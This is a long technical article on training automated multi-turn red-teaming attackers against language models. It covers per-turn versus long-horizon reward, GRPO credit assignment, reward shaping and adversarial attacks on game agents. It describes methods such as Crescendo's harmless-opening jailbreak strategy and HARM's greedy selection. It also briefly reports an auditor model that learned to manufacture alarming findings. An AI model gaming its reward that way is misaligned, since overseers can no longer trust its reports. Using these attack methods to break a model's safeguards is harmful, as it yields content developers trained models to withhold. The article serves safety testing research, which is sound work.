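# Myopic and long-horizon optimization in training multi-turn adversarial agents

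## What an attacker is trained to maximise over a conversation

Automated red teaming uses one AI system to search for safety failures in another. The name comes from security work, where a red team plays the adversary to find its own side's weaknesses before a real adversary does. Red teaming a language model mostly means trying to get it to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. People used to do this by hand, typing prompts and reading the replies. In the automated version, a developer trains a second language model to write the prompts.

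That second model may have a single message or a whole conversation to work with. A conversation gives it more options but makes the training objective harder to specify, because a message that scores badly can still help a later one succeed. Per-turn optimization, also called myopic or greedy, misses this delayed effect because it credits each message only with the score of the immediate reply. Trajectory-level optimization credits messages with what the whole conversation achieves.

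### Attacker, target and judge

The attacker is a model trained to make another model, the target, fail a safety test. Many papers call the target the victim. The judge is a classifier or a third language model that scores how harmful the target's reply is. A turn is one attacker message and the target's reply, and a trajectory is the whole conversation.

Every trajectory starts from a test goal, a short description of content the target should withhold. Goals usually come from public benchmarks. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, trained their attacker on goals from one collection and tested it on 543 goals from three others, after removing overlapping entries. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* also describes using a capable model to brainstorm goals and to judge whether an attack worked.

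The standard measure is the attack success rate, written ASR@k: the share of test goals on which at least one of k attempted conversations succeeds. With a limit of $T$ turns per conversation and a set $X$ of goals, Park and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_T@k = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ \max_{1\le i\le k} \mathbf{1}_{\le T}(\tau_i(x)),$$

where $\tau_i(x)$ is the i-th conversation about goal $x$, and the indicator equals 1 if that conversation succeeds within $T$ turns and 0 otherwise. Their main results allow three conversations of five turns each.

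Because the formula takes a maximum over k conversations, two attackers with the same score at k = 1 can have different scores at higher k. An attacker with a 30% chance of success in each conversation, whatever the goal, will reach about 66% at k = 3, while one that always succeeds on 30% of the goals and never on the rest will stay at 30%. The measure also does not depend on when success comes, so a target that gives way on the first turn counts the same as one that resists until the fifth.

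Developers train attackers mainly because human red teaming is slow. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which covers an internal attacker of the same name, describes human red teaming as valuable but hard to scale, and unable to supply enough varied examples to train against. The attacker sends a prompt, observes the reply and tries again. It specialises in prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that another model will read. In a replica of an earlier public contest, it found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 against them. Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method that would match the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists that goal as completed in October 2026, after a comparison between an automated system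 and several months of bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

### A conversation as a decision process

To train an attacker over several turns, researchers use the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. Park and colleagues map its four parts onto a conversation as follows.

- The state is the goal together with every message and reply so far.
- The action is the attacker's whole next message. (A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, but the decision that matters here is the message.)
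- The transition is the target's reply, which joins the history and so makes the next state.
- The reward is the judge's score for that reply, measured against the original goal.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This holds almost trivially here because the state already contains the full history. The transition is random because the target samples its words. *There are Levels to It* (2025) writes the probability of moving to a given next state as the product of the probabilities the target assigns to each token of its reply. The attacker may also lack some information, such as instructions hidden from the user, so *DREAM* (2025) uses a partially observable version of the process, in which the attacker keeps a running estimate of what it cannot see.

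The conversation also needs a stopping rule, and this rule determines which reply counts as the final one. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) ends the conversation as soon as a reply scores above a success threshold, or at the turn limit. Park and colleagues run every training conversation for the same fixed number of turns.

The attacker's reward depends on a judge, which can be wrong. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, built an attacker-training loop at an Australian bank and found that the judge sometimes credited a violation of the chosen policy when none had occurred. Training can make such errors worse. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they scored each investigation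 on its own, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. Park and colleagues take the common precaution of using one judge for training and another for the reported results. In everything that follows, "harmful" means "scored as harmful by the judge", which sometimes differs greatly from what is actually harmful.

With rewards in place, the return from turn $t$ is the sum of rewards from that turn onward, with later ones possibly counting for less:

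$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Only the immediate reward counts at $\gamma = 0$, while at $\gamma = 1$ a reward four turns away counts as much as one now. The return can also be written recursively as $R_t = r_t + \gamma R_{t+1}$, which is often more convenient. In this form, the return for a message is its own reward plus the discounted return from the next turn onward.

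### Three objectives and two paths

An attacker could maximise at least three different things with this machinery.

An attacker could be trained to maximise each turn's immediate score $r_t$ separately. Xiong and colleagues describe earlier methods that did this, in which the attacker samples several candidate messages at each turn, the target answers each one, a reward model scores the answers, and the top-ranked messages become training data. The attacker could instead maximise the discounted sum of scores over the conversation, as Park and colleagues do. They set $\gamma$ to 1 in their experiments so that discounting would not confound their comparison of credit rules. A third option is to maximise only the score of the final reply. This outcome reward is the main training signal in *TROJail*.

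A small example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a conversation has two turns and the attacker can take one of two paths. On the direct path, it makes its target request immediately and the reply scores 0.3, then it asks again and the reply scores 0.2. On the setup path, the reply to its first message scores 0, but that message changes the context enough that the next reply scores 0.8. This first message is a setup turn, meaning a turn that scores little itself but makes a later turn more likely to succeed.

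| Objective | Direct path | Setup path | Opening it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate score at turn 1 | 0.3 | 0 | Direct |
| Discounted sum | 0.3 + 0.2γ | 0.8γ | Setup, if γ > 0.5 |
| Final-reply score | 0.2 | 0.8 | Setup |

The middle row comes from comparing the two paths' discounted returns. The setup path's return is higher when $0.8\gamma > 0.3 + 0.2\gamma$, which simplifies to $0.6\gamma > 0.3$, or $\gamma > 0.5$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, both paths return 0.4.

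The per-turn objective leaves the later score out of the calculation for the first message, so the attacker never sends the opening message that leads to the 0.8. Liu and colleagues count a reply as a clear break when the attacker's reward exceeds 0.75. By that standard the direct path fails on both turns, and a tester using a per-turn attacker would report that this target had resisted the attack.

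A longer setup needs a higher discount factor to be worthwhile. If the example has three setup turns before the 0.8, while the direct path still scores 0.3 and 0.2 and then nothing, the setup path wins only if $0.8\gamma^3 > 0.3 + 0.2\gamma$. This requires $\gamma$ to be above about 0.84, so a discount factor high enough to favour the setup path over two turns can be too low over four.

The example is stylised in giving the setup turn a score of zero, but this is not obviously unfair to per-turn training. Xiong and colleagues plotted judge scores turn by turn in successful attacks and found that they stayed low and then jumped at the last turn. Some of that pattern probably follows from their stopping rule, since a conversation that ends at the first reply above the threshold can't have an earlier one above it. But the rule would also have allowed a steady climb, and the harm scores did not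 show one. If a different judge gave the setup reply 0.4 for partial progress, the greedy rule would pick the setup path too, and a longer horizon would not be needed to explain the choice.

The two far-sighted objectives also rank some conversations differently. A third way to play might score 0.45 on both replies. With $\gamma = 1$ its sum is 0.9, which beats the setup path's 0.8, even though neither reply comes near a clear break. A summed reward can therefore train an attacker to prefer conversations that are mildly bad throughout. The final-reply score avoids this, but if a conversation continues after a success and the target then refuses, the last reply scores low even though ASR@k would count the conversation as a win. Ending the conversation at the first success, as Xiong and colleagues do, removes most of that problem.

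Giving an attacker a reward at every turn is not the same as per-turn optimization. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which studies ordinary agents such as search assistants, distinguishes a terminal reward (only the final result counts), a delayed reward (intermediate and final scores are merged into one total at the end) and explicit rewards at each turn. The paper points out that the delayed and per-turn versions have the same return, since only the timing of the scores differs. Training is myopic when the sum of rewards is cut off after the current turn. An attacker scored after every reply can still learn to plan, as long as early messages also get credit for later scores.

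### How GRPO turns scores into updates

An objective defines which conversations are better, and the training algorithm uses it to update the attacker's weights. Most recent work on multi-turn attackers uses some form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems.

Start from the expected reward $J$ of an attacker with weights $\theta$. Write $R$ for the reward of a whole conversation and $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability the attacker gives to the messages it wrote in that conversation. A standard identity gives the direction in which to move the weights:

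$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The first expression makes the messages in a conversation more likely in proportion to the conversation's reward. The second subtracts a baseline $b$, which leaves the average update unchanged because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ averages to zero, but makes individual updates much less noisy. The difference $R - b$, called the advantage, is how much better the attacker did than the baseline. The messages become more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

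The open question is where $b$ comes from. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a separate network to predict it, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ conversations for the same goal, takes the mean reward $\mu$ as the baseline, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

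The mean includes the conversation's own reward, so the argument about baselines does not strictly hold, but before the division this only shrinks the average update slightly. To keep training stable, one further term clips the update so that a single batch cannot move the attacker too far, and another penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

This calculation can be applied to a group of four conversations from the two-path example, three on the direct path and one on the setup path. If the final reply is rewarded, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, with mean 0.35 and standard deviation about 0.26. Each direct conversation gets an advantage of −0.58 and the setup conversation gets +1.73. If only the opening messages are scored, each by its immediate reply, the rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The advantages are then +0.58 for each direct opening and −1.73 for the setup opening.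 Changing which reply is rewarded therefore reverses the direction of the push on each opening message but not its strength.

GRPO compares each conversation's score with the others in its group, so a group in which every conversation scores the same provides no training signal. Liu and colleagues discard groups whose scores have a standard deviation below 0.001. For the remaining groups, they add 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing by it, so that trivial differences in score don't produce large updates. They also prefer graded scores to pass or fail, because graded scores distinguish partial engagement from flat refusal even when neither is a success.

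A final-reply reward favours the setup path only once some conversation in the group has taken it. If the attacker opens with a setup turn in one of every fifty conversations, a group of 12, the size Liu and colleagues use, has about a 22% chance of including at least one. A group of 64, the size Shao and colleagues used for mathematics, has about a 73% chance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with its peers. A far-sighted objective is therefore not enough to produce far-sighted behaviour. Training must also sample enough conversations to include the setup path, and each sample is a full conversation with the target.

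Standard GRPO also gives every token in a conversation the same advantage. In the group above, the setup message and the later message that exploited it both get +1.73, and a pointless message between them would have got the same. Working out how much each turn contributed is called credit assignment, and several later methods approach it by giving each turn its own score.

### Horizon, adaptation and search

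"Long-horizon attacker" can mean three separate things, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The reward horizon determines which scores count towards each message during training. An adaptive attacker reads each reply before choosing its next message, while an open-loop attacker writes all its messages in advance. Test-time search means trying several candidates during an actual attack and keeping the best, without changing the weights.

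A long reward horizon doesn't require the attacker to adapt to the target's replies. In SEMA (Park et al., 2026), the attacker plans the whole conversation in advance and earns its reward on the last turn. This would work well in the two-path example, because the scores are fixed and the replies give the attacker no new information. It would work less well against an unpredictable target. Suppose the setup takes hold only half the time, and the planned follow-up scores 0.8 when it does and 0 when it doesn't. An open-loop attacker that commits to the setup path expects 0.4 on the final reply. An adaptive attacker with the same objective could see that the setup had failed and fall back on a direct request worth 0.3, which raises its expected score to 0.55.

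Attackers that adapt to the target but are trained only on the next reply are also common. The per-turn methods that Xiong and colleagues criticise adapt to the target's replies, but their training credits each message only for the reply that immediately follows. Such an attacker can look flexible in a transcript even though its training gave it no reason to send messages that help only later in the conversation.

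Search muddies things further, because it can supply foresight that training left out. Give a greedily trained attacker a simulator of the target, let it play each opening two turns deep, and it will find the 0.8. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that has both. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, partly because success in its tasks is sparse and comes late. But before committing to an attack, it can also send a candidate to a simulator, read how the target would behave, and revise. If such an attacker finds a failure that takes dozens of steps to unfold, the finding alone won't tell you whether to thank the training or the simulator. (Search can also happen during training: *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) has the attacker explore several branches of a conversation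 while it learns.)

This makes head-to-head results harder to interpret than they seem. Park and colleagues compare their attacker with SEMA, which divides credit differently and, unlike theirs, does not adapt to replies, so the gap in success rates can't be attributed to credit assignment alone. They also ran a baseline with last-turn credit. A comparison like this, which changes only the attacker's reward, is much better evidence about the effect of the horizon.

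## Greedy and far-sighted adversaries before language models, 1999 to 2022

Reinforcement learning researchers studied the choice between greedy and far-sighted optimization long before anyone trained one language model to attack another. Theorists found conditions under which taking the best immediate step is good enough. From 2017, other researchers built both greedy and far-sighted adversaries against game-playing agents and measured how much each one reduced the agent's reward.

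### When the immediate score is enough

How short-sighted greedy choice is depends on the score it uses. If the score for a turn included the value of everything that turn makes possible, picking the highest score every time would be the best overall strategy. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out the mathematics for this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), though their goal was to speed up learning.

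Learning from a rare reward is slow, so engineers often add small rewards for apparent progress. This practice, known as shaping, can backfire. Klassen (2016) describes in lecture slides a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards its goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

The remedy is to assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to add reward only for changes in potential:

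$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, riding in a circle now earns nothing extra, because the agent loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in. Over a whole trajectory, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. Ng and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the problem.

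The most useful potential is $V^*(s)$, the highest expected return available from state $s$. With that choice the shaped reward averages zero for a best move and is negative for any other, so a greedy agent plays optimally. In the two-path example, with $\gamma = 1$ and summed scores, the best return from the start is 0.8. The two openings then score

$$\text{direct: } 0.3 + 0.2 - 0.8 = -0.3, \qquad \text{setup: } 0 + 0.8 - 0.8 = 0.$$

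The greedy rule now picks the setup turn.

However, computing $V^*$ requires solving the original problem, so in practice the potential is an estimate. If the attacker estimates the position after the setup turn at less than 0.5, the greedy rule goes back to the direct request. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) bounds the loss from such errors. If the estimate is off by $\epsilon$, greedy choice can lose an amount of order $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Optimizing $k$ shaped steps together reduces the bound to order $\gamma^k\epsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the multiplier on $\epsilon$ falls from 9 for one step to about 1.4 for five. A good estimate of future value and a long horizon can therefore partly substitute for each other, but an attacker with neither can do badly. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the related point that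 lowering the discount factor amounts to shortening the horizon and guessing that the future is worth zero. Per-turn optimization is the extreme case, with a discount factor of zero.

Conversations with a turn limit need one more precaution. After $H$ steps the shaped return is

$$R' = R + \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0),$$

and *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the final state's potential therefore biases the result. Suppose a conversation hits its limit straight after the setup turn. It has produced nothing harmful, yet with the potentials above it earns the same shaped total as one that went on to score 0.8. Setting the potential to zero wherever a conversation ends removes the bias. The same care applies to the process rewards that later conversation attackers use.

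### Diminishing returns

Greedy choice can also do well with an ordinary score if the problem has the right structure. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) studies problems in which a planner picks items one at a time and sees how each turns out before picking the next. In an example from the paper, the planner places sensors that sometimes fail. A greedy planner puts each new sensor where it expects to cover the most extra area, given which earlier sensors work.

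Write $\psi$ for everything observed so far and $\Delta(e\mid\psi)$ for the expected gain from picking item $e$ next. The theorem needs two conditions. Gains must never be negative, and they must not grow as observations accumulate:

$$\Delta(e\mid\psi) \ \ge\ \Delta(e\mid\psi') \quad\text{whenever } \psi' \text{ contains } \psi.$$

An item is thus never worth more, in expectation, when picked later than when picked earlier. Under these conditions, $k$ greedy picks achieve at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best adaptive strategy achieves with $k$ picks.

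This is because adding all $k$ of the best strategy's picks to what the greedy planner already has would close the gap between them. By diminishing returns, none of those picks can add more than the best single pick available now, which is the one the greedy planner makes. Each greedy pick therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap. After $k$ picks, at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original gap remains, which is always below $1/e$ and is about 33% for five picks.

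A weaker guarantee holds when the planner scores its options imprecisely. If every pick has at least half the best available gain, the planner achieves at least $1 - e^{-1/2}$, or about 39%, of the optimal value.

Some red teaming probably comes close to meeting these conditions. A tester who sends separate prompts to fresh copies of a target, hoping to cover as many kinds of failure as possible, is in much the same position as someone placing sensors. Within a single conversation, a setup turn breaks the second condition. To see this, recast the two-path example as a choice of two messages from four:

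- a direct request, which adds 0.3
- a repeat of that request, which adds 0.2
- a setup message, which adds 0 by itself
- a follow-up, which adds 0.8 if the setup message is already there and 0 otherwise

The follow-up's gain rises from 0 to 0.8 once the setup message is in place, which violates the condition. A greedy attacker takes the two direct requests for a total of 0.5, or 62.5% of the available 0.8. If the condition held, the theorem would guarantee at least 75% with two picks. Without it, the greedy attacker has no guaranteed minimum share. If the direct requests were worth only 0.03 and 0.02, the attacker would still choose them and get about 6% of the best total.

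Golovin and Krause say explicitly that their framework doesn't cover synergies between items. It also doesn't cover picks that change the underlying state. Placing a sensor reveals whether it works but doesn't change the other sensors, whereas a message can change how the target responds to everything after it.

This doesn't guarantee that far-sighted methods will do well. Without diminishing returns, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a reasonable fraction of the best result in general, under standard complexity assumptions. The hard cases in the proof are treasure hunts, where groups of items jointly encode the treasure's location in a complicated way. Similarly, a target that fails only after one obscure sequence of messages would be hard for any attacker to break.

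### Attacks on game-playing agents

The first direct tests came from attacks on agents that other researchers had trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to choose actions. In most of these experiments, the adversary tried to reduce the agent's total reward by making tiny changes to what the agent observed, such as the pixels of a game screen, but could not change the game itself.

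The simplest adversary perturbs every frame independently. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argued that this ignores how frames depend on one another. In Pong, for example, misleading the agent while the ball is far from its paddle doesn't reduce its reward. Their timed attack perturbs a frame only when the agent strongly prefers its favourite action to its least favourite, and then pushes the agent towards the least favourite. Across five Atari games, this reduced the agent's reward as much as attacking every frame did, while perturbing about 25% of frames on average.

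The timed attack is less far-sighted than it looks, because it examines only the current frame. Its foresight comes indirectly from the agent's preferences, which the agent learned by training on long-run reward.

Lin and colleagues' other method, the "enchanting" attack, planned ahead. It used a video-prediction model to search for actions that would bring the game as close as possible to a target state, perturbed the screen so that the agent took the first of those actions, and then planned again. In three of the five games it succeeded more than 70% of the time over horizons of up to about 40 steps. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where randomly appearing enemies made the future harder to predict. The target states were chosen at random, and the paper reports success rates for this attack rather than lost reward. The experiment therefore shows that an adversary can steer an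 agent over many steps, but not that steering does more damage than greedy attacks.

Later attacks needed even fewer interventions. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced one attack that picks critical moments to strike and another that trains an adversary to decide when to strike and which wrong action to induce. According to the survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the critical-moment attack needed one step in a driving simulator and two in Pong and Breakout. The trained adversary needed fewer than five in four simulated robot tasks.

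In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary on the full return. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the agent and its environment form a Markov decision process for the adversary, whose reward at each step is the negative of the agent's. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the adversary without access to the agent's internals.

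They tested it on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward, and compared it with attacks that optimise each step separately. One of these, maximal action difference, changes the agent's action as much as possible. Another, Robust Sarsa, pushes the agent towards the action with the lowest estimated long-run value. All the attacks had the same limit on the size of each perturbation. The figures below are the agent's average reward per episode, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

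| Task | No attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 1410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 1836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 5687 | 1759 | 268 | −872 |

In the last two tasks, Robust Sarsa nearly stopped the robot, while the learned adversary made it move backwards. This ordering fits the theory of shaping. Maximal action difference does not estimate future value. Robust Sarsa does, but its estimate assumes no further attacks, so it is wrong for an adversary that attacks at every step.

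The size of the advantage is less certain. In Walker2d the gap between the two strongest attacks is 250 points, while rewards under each vary by more than 500 from episode to episode. Zhang and colleagues also trained 100 to 200 adversaries for each agent and reported the strongest, but trained 30 value functions for Robust Sarsa. Taking the best of more attempts would favour the learned adversary even if the methods were equally good.

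Their defensive results may matter more for safety testing. Under the learned adversary, an agent trained against an earlier, weaker per-step attack still fell to −672 in Ant and to 291 in Hopper, where an agent with no defensive training scored 636. When they instead trained the agent alongside a learned adversary and added a smoothness constraint, its worst result in Ant was 3765.

### A better objective that trained badly

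*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) applied the word "myopic" to these per-step attacks and proved that four common types can each miss the strongest available attack. Made-up numbers can illustrate the paper's argument about one type, which makes the agent's best action less likely at every step.

Suppose an agent can leave a maze for a reward of 0.5 or walk on to a junction, where one branch pays 1 and the other pays 0. It walks on with probability 0.6 and picks the better branch with probability 0.6. An adversary can shift either probability by 0.3. Without an attack, walking on is worth 0.6, so it is the agent's best action, and the per-step adversary discourages it. But the adversary will also attack at the junction, where it can cut the expected reward to 0.3. It should therefore encourage the agent to walk on:

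$$\text{per-step: } 0.3(0.3) + 0.7(0.5) = 0.44, \qquad \text{far-sighted: } 0.9(0.3) + 0.1(0.5) = 0.32.$$

Without an attack, the agent's expected value is 0.56. A greedy adversary would have chosen correctly if it had valued the junction at 0.3, the junction's value under attack.

In Atari games, however, the better objective often did worse in practice. Sun and colleagues compared that per-step attack, MinBest, with Zhang's learned adversary and with their own far-sighted method, PA-AD. These are some of the agent's average rewards:

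| Game | No attack | MinBest | Zhang's learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |

Zhang's adversary barely affected these agents. Its objective was correct, but it had to learn to produce an image-sized perturbation for every frame, and it did not converge in the training allowed. PA-AD had the same number of training steps, but its learned "director" has the easier task of choosing which action to push the agent towards. A separate calculation then finds the pixel changes that do this. Unlike Zhang's method, that calculation needs access to the agent's network.

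PA-AD was not always much stronger than other attacks. In Seaquest it cut the reward to 2304, against 2337 for an improved version of MinBest, and on HalfCheetah Zhang's adversary remained stronger. Still, the Atari results show that whether a far-sighted objective has a better optimum is a separate question from whether training will find it.

### From games to conversations

The basic construction applies directly to conversation attacks, with the target and its judge as the attacker's environment. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later showed that an attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, while the defence problem is NP-hard. The polynomial-time result is less useful to a conversation attacker because every possible conversation history is a separate state.

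The convergence problem may carry over too, since the number of possible messages is enormous. But a language model can write sensible messages before any attack training, whereas Zhang's adversary started out little better than random noise.

Rewards in the game experiments came directly from the game or simulator, so they did not depend on a judge that could score a reply wrongly. Simulation also took little enough compute for Sun and colleagues to train each adversary on at least 5 million frames. Conversations take more compute because every step requires a language model to write a reply and usually another to score it.

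Perturbing a frame in Atari changed what the agent saw but not the true state of the game, whereas an attacker's message stays in the conversation. Setup turns should therefore be able to achieve more in a conversation than they could in Atari, although these experiments can't confirm it. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the reward horizon. The closest match to per-turn optimization would be an attack that maximized the agent's immediate loss of reward, but none of the per-step attacks did this directly. They used proxies such as the change in the agent's action, so part of the learned adversaries' advantage may have come from optimizing the right quantity rather than from looking further ahead.

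## Choosing the best next message, 2022 to early 2025

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained an early attacker that asked one question per conversation. The target was a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker also started from Gopher. Before reinforcement learning, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and a classifier labelled 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive. The researchers then trained the attacker to maximise the classifier's score, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. At the weakest penalty, more than 40% of replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the same word.

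With one question per conversation, the immediate score and the score of the whole conversation are the same, so nobody had to choose a horizon. The choice matters only in longer conversations. Perez and colleagues also tried these, letting the attacker and target talk for up to eight turns, and offensive replies became more common as the conversations went on. They prompted this conversational attacker but did not train it.

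They also found that the longer a run of offensive replies was, the more likely the next reply was to be offensive. This may partly be a selection effect, since long runs will tend to come from conversations on topics the chatbot already handled badly.

### Harmless-looking openings

Crescendo, a scripted attack from Russinovich, Salem and Eldan's *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), gave better evidence that early messages matter. It opens with a general question and moves towards the goal in small steps, building on the target's replies. The attacker was GPT-4, which followed written instructions and examples without additional training.

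One experiment tested a three-message sequence with and without its opening message. The task was a mild one, getting Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The model complied with the last message 99.9% of the time after the full sequence, but only 17.3% of the time without the opening. The opening message was a harmless history question, so a judge of harm would presumably have scored the model's reply to it near zero. The message therefore fits the definition of a setup turn.

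The wording of the last message also mattered. When Russinovich and colleagues changed it but kept the same lead-up, compliance fell below 1%. This result comes from one sequence on one model, and they measured compliance by the probability that the reply began with "Sure", so the exact percentages should be treated as rough.

On 50 harder goals, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of attempts against GPT-4, compared with 40.0% for the best of four other methods. Against Gemini Pro, the figures were 82.6% and 42.4%. Harmless openings alone may not explain these gaps, because the automated version of Crescendo could also withdraw a refused message and reword it, up to ten times per conversation.

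### The per-turn recipe

People designed Crescendo's plan, but a trained attacker has to learn which messages are worth sending. The easiest training signal is the score of the target's next reply.

Given a goal $x$ and the conversation so far, $h$, the attacker samples $K$ candidate messages $m_1,\dots,m_K$ and keeps the one whose reply $y_k$ gets the highest score $r$ from the judge:

$$m^* = m_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\max_{k}\, r(x, y_k).$$

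The conversation continues from $m^*$, and the attacker samples again at the next turn. Afterwards, the developer trains the attacker to make the kept messages more likely by maximising $\log \pi_\theta(m^*\mid h)$, which is called rejection sampling fine-tuning. Another version pairs a high-scoring message with a low-scoring one and trains the attacker to prefer the first.

The recipe can remove setup turns quickly. If an attacker in the two-path example opens with the setup message nine times in ten and samples ten openings, at least one will be the direct request with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. The recipe then selects the direct request, which scores 0.3 against 0 for the setup message. If the retrained attacker reproduces its training data, it will open directly 65% of the time, and after a second round, more than 99.9% of the time. The attacker unlearns the setup path despite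 initially sampling it most of the time, whereas the concern about GRPO in section one was that training might never sample that path.

### HARM

The clearest example of this recipe is HARM, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter attacker to imitate people, using 38,961 human red-teaming conversations that Anthropic had published. They then sampled several attacker messages at each turn against three target models and kept the one that drew the least safe reply. They retrained the attacker on a mix of these selected messages and the human conversations. They considered PPO but judged it too slow for conversations.

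The main measure was the flipping rate, the share of conversations in which the safety score falls by at least some threshold from one turn to the next. It rose for all three targets after the reward-based training, most of all for targets that had rarely flipped before. In a smaller test against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an untrained GPT-3.5 attacker did better than the imitation-only version of HARM but worse than the reward-trained one.

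So greedy selection improved a conversation attacker. But the flipping rate can miss gradual failures, because it compares only neighbouring turns. If a target's safety scores are 8, 6, 4, 2, 0, the score drops by 8 in total, but the conversation never flips at a threshold of 6. Zhang and colleagues also tracked the average safety score at each turn. Under the imitation-only attacker, it fell steadily for four of six targets, and fell then recovered for the other two.

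A second complication is that HARM's attacker never chose its own first message. Every conversation began with a question from a bank of about 129,000, which GPT-3.5 had written to cover eight categories of risk. This kept the tests varied, but even a long-horizon reward could not have taught the attacker to open with a harmless message, only to use setup turns from the second turn onward.

Zhang and colleagues also used HARM defensively. They took 3,808 questions that a model called Zephyr had answered badly, paired each with a better answer and added the pairs to the model's training data. Zephyr's flipping rate fell significantly, but the model also refused 16.0% of safe requests in a separate test, up from 2.8%. The failures came from single questions, so we can't tell from this result whether failures found by the greedy conversation attacker would have made good training data.

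### What greedy selection does well, and where it fails

Greedy selection gets a useful score from every target reply, so testing eight candidates at each of five turns yields 40 scores from 40 replies. Eight full five-turn conversations also use 40 replies, but yield only eight scores if the reward is based on the final reply. To measure what each candidate leads to, a developer would have to continue the conversation to the end for all eight candidates at every turn, which takes $8\times(5+4+3+2+1)=120$ replies.

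All the candidates at a turn share the same history, so differences in their scores come only from the messages and from randomness in the target and the judge. The target can also answer the candidates in parallel. The final training step is ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, which avoids some of the instability of reinforcement learning.

Besides losing setup turns, the attacker may learn to provoke refusals. A refusal scores badly at once, but the recipe keeps whichever candidate happened to draw the best reply, which favours risky messages. Suppose four candidates are reliable messages that always score 0.3, and four are risky ones that score 0.8 a tenth of the time and otherwise draw a refusal. The risky messages average only 0.08, but there is a 34% chance that at least one of them succeeds and becomes the training example. The recipe then discards the refused candidates, so the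 attacker gets little practice at recovering from a refusal, even though in a real attack it sends one message per turn and any refusal normally stays in the conversation.

An early refusal can make the rest of an attack less effective. Xiong and colleagues inserted extra messages, at six levels of harmfulness, at the start or middle of existing conversations. Moderately harmful insertions raised the average score of the final reply. The most harmful ones, which the target refused outright, lowered it well below the average without any insertion. This result also gives some support to greedy selection, because messages with a higher immediate score also raised the final score, up to a point.

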